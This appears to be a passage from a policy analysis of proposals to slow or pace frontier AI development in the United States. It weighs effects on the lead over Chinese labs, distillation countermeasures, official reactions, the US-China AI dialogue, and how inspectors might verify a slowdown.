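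ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. It concludes that this would reduce American labs' lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, halving American computing power would shorten the 13-month lead by only a quarter.

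Deeper cuts would leave much less. The AI Futures Project proposes four options:

- a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making labs use all their chips to serve customers;
- a rule that labs use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish;
- a ban on using any model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training;
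- a limit on the risk each lab may create, as judged by outside assessors.

The second option would leave 5 percent of labs' computing power for making models more capable, a tenfold cut if they now use half. At the rate above, this would eventually use up about 11 of the 13 months and reduce the actual lead to about one month. Chinese labs could also read the published safety research, including any findings that made models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also argues that American labs are so easy to steal from that racing might give China superhuman AI almost immediately, and that slowing down while improving security could produce a bigger lead later.

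ChinaTalk also names Avi Parrack of Forethought and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment among those who have described how the United States might pace AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines pacing as going faster when security and institutions are ready and slower when they aren't. He thinks a full halt would be a blunder because the country would resume from a worse position. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one.

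In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep developing at full speed but hold finished models back for longer to test them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap with Chinese labs and perhaps widen it, since they would have only older models to copy. In its example, a six-month delay deprives Chinese labs of about six months of fresh models, so the ranking hardly changes.

If copying instead closes half the distance to the best public model, a six-month delay increases the true lead from 6.5 to 9.5 months but shrinks the gap between public models to 3.5 months. China would appear to be catching up while falling further behind. A delay also doesn't stop spies from stealing a model before its release.

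American labs are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures may have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find workarounds. ChinaTalk points out that labs can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes for a customer, and coding is where Chinese labs seem to have copied most. If the measures worked perfectly, Chinese labs would fall 13 months behind. They would still catch up after 26 months if American labs worked at half speed, because they have to make up the same distance through their own work. Until then, the American lead would be twice as large as it would be without the measures.

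A slowdown would also cost American labs sales. ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of that money to go to Chinese labs.

### If China changes its own speed

The calculations so far assume that Chinese labs' own work continues at today's speed. With American labs at half speed, the lead would then last 26 months. It would last only 13 months if a Chinese mobilization made Chinese labs' own work 50 percent faster, and 52 months if they slowed to three-quarters of today's speed. If they also slowed to half speed, the lead would last indefinitely. How the Chinese government interprets a slowdown could therefore matter as much as the size of the lead.

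Even a rival government that believed the United States was holding back might speed up, as the foreign lab did in the earlier contest model when its American rivals spent less. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would instead regulate its labs too, because it also wants AI to be safe.

A third possibility is that China would change little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chip production, tolerate weaker models in the meantime, and win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A government with that plan has less reason to speed up when American labs slow down. But this is an outsider's interpretation, and Chinese leaders could change their minds if AI began to improve itself quickly.

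### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's September proposal. *China Daily* called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The blogger Alberto quotes the *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the *Global Times* that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said, as quoted in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026).

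These critics could cite much of Amodei's essay, which asked for stricter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to hold China back first, so the measures that would make a slowdown safer for the United States also make it look less like restraint.

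Although state media has been hostile, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously and is planning a lot of regulation, but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. According to Sinocism's *Sharp China*, the minister of state security has discussed risks to political security and data. A government can worry about those risks without wanting to limit how fast models improve, and the show's hosts think a pacing deal with American labs is unlikely.

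President Trump also rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should answer for what they create but that America had to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give up the country's competitive edge and that companies could regulate themselves.

A bigger lead might not change these views. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need to slow down comfortably. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred that they wanted the largest lead possible. She argues that people who fear losing the race keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it can't use the extra power to build better models without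 the advanced chips it lacks.

Chinese officials had little reason in 2026 to interpret cooperation between American labs as a slowdown. The president had rejected a slowdown, the labs had been sharing data since April to stop Chinese copying, and the director of national intelligence was running the new task force. Officials in Beijing would struggle to tell whether confidential meetings between labs and security officials concerned a slowdown or cyber weapons. A broker could reduce their suspicion by publishing its rules and keeping defence officials out of its routine work, but it would still answer to a government that wants to win the AI race.

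### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by" November, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says "in" November. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had urged the two governments to discuss limiting the pace of development, but neither mentions this in the quoted statements.

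The agreement left out most practical details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would disclose, or when it would open. In November, nearly seven weeks after the summit, Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

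Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for such a channel to work, both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The United States has no compulsory federal reporting, so a domestic broker that could require reports would make the channel more useful, even if the broker never slowed a lab down.

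Warnings could still fail to arrive when they matter most. Trivium's podcast suggests that China would close itself off after a major AI security incident rather than share what had happened, based on how it handled COVID-19. McGuire said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Amodei recognises that agreements with China would get harder as they became more ambitious. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The September dialogue covers some of the groundwork for testing but nothing more ambitious.

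### What a broker would have to show China

An announcement that American labs had slowed down wouldn't convince China, because labs can keep improving models they never release. Chinese officials would want to know how many chips the labs were running and for what purpose, when each lab had finished its latest model, and how it was using that model internally. This is much of the information a domestic broker would promise to keep confidential.

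The AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). It expects international limits to require more access than domestic ones; for example, auditors might need to monitor the traffic inside data centres. The group also favours publishing all AI research under an international deal, but is more doubtful about the United States doing so alone.

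AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler method of verification, in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside frontier labs, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. It argues that governments could do this now if they wanted a slowdown, without waiting years for better technology. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* replies that nobody could verify compliance inside an authoritarian country as large as China, so a deal would restrain only the United States. Inspectors could verify some compliance at the labs China declared, but they couldn't find a data centre that it hid.

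Inspectors with that much access would also see how American labs build their models, including details like the ones Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A Chinese inspector might learn more from a month of work logs than a Chinese lab could from training on millions of answers from American models. American inspectors in China would probably learn less of technical value, because Chinese labs are behind. Exchanging inspectors on equal terms could therefore shrink the American labs' lead more than the slowdown itself would.

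Some limits would require less disclosure than others. To verify a pause, inspectors would only need to confirm that the labs' chips were idle or serving customers. A cap on the size of training runs would require records of computing use, and a waiting period would require close monitoring of researchers' work. The limits that are easiest to prove to rival states aren't always the most effective at slowing domestic labs, since a cap misses progress that comes from better methods.

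The broker could also publish its rules and certify that all American labs were following them, without releasing any lab's reports. This would keep the labs' ranking secret, but China would have to trust the American government's certification. Proof strong enough to convince China that the American frontier had stopped advancing would also help China estimate how close it was to that frontier, which could make a highly decisive race more dangerous.

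The Schiff–Banks bill would make labs' notices of agreed delays confidential, so China might learn of a delay only if the labs announced it. A law that set up a broker could require officials to announce every slowdown and publish its terms. It would also have to specify in advance which records a future treaty might open to foreign inspectors. Otherwise, a lab that feared its reports might reach Beijing would have good reason to tell the broker less.
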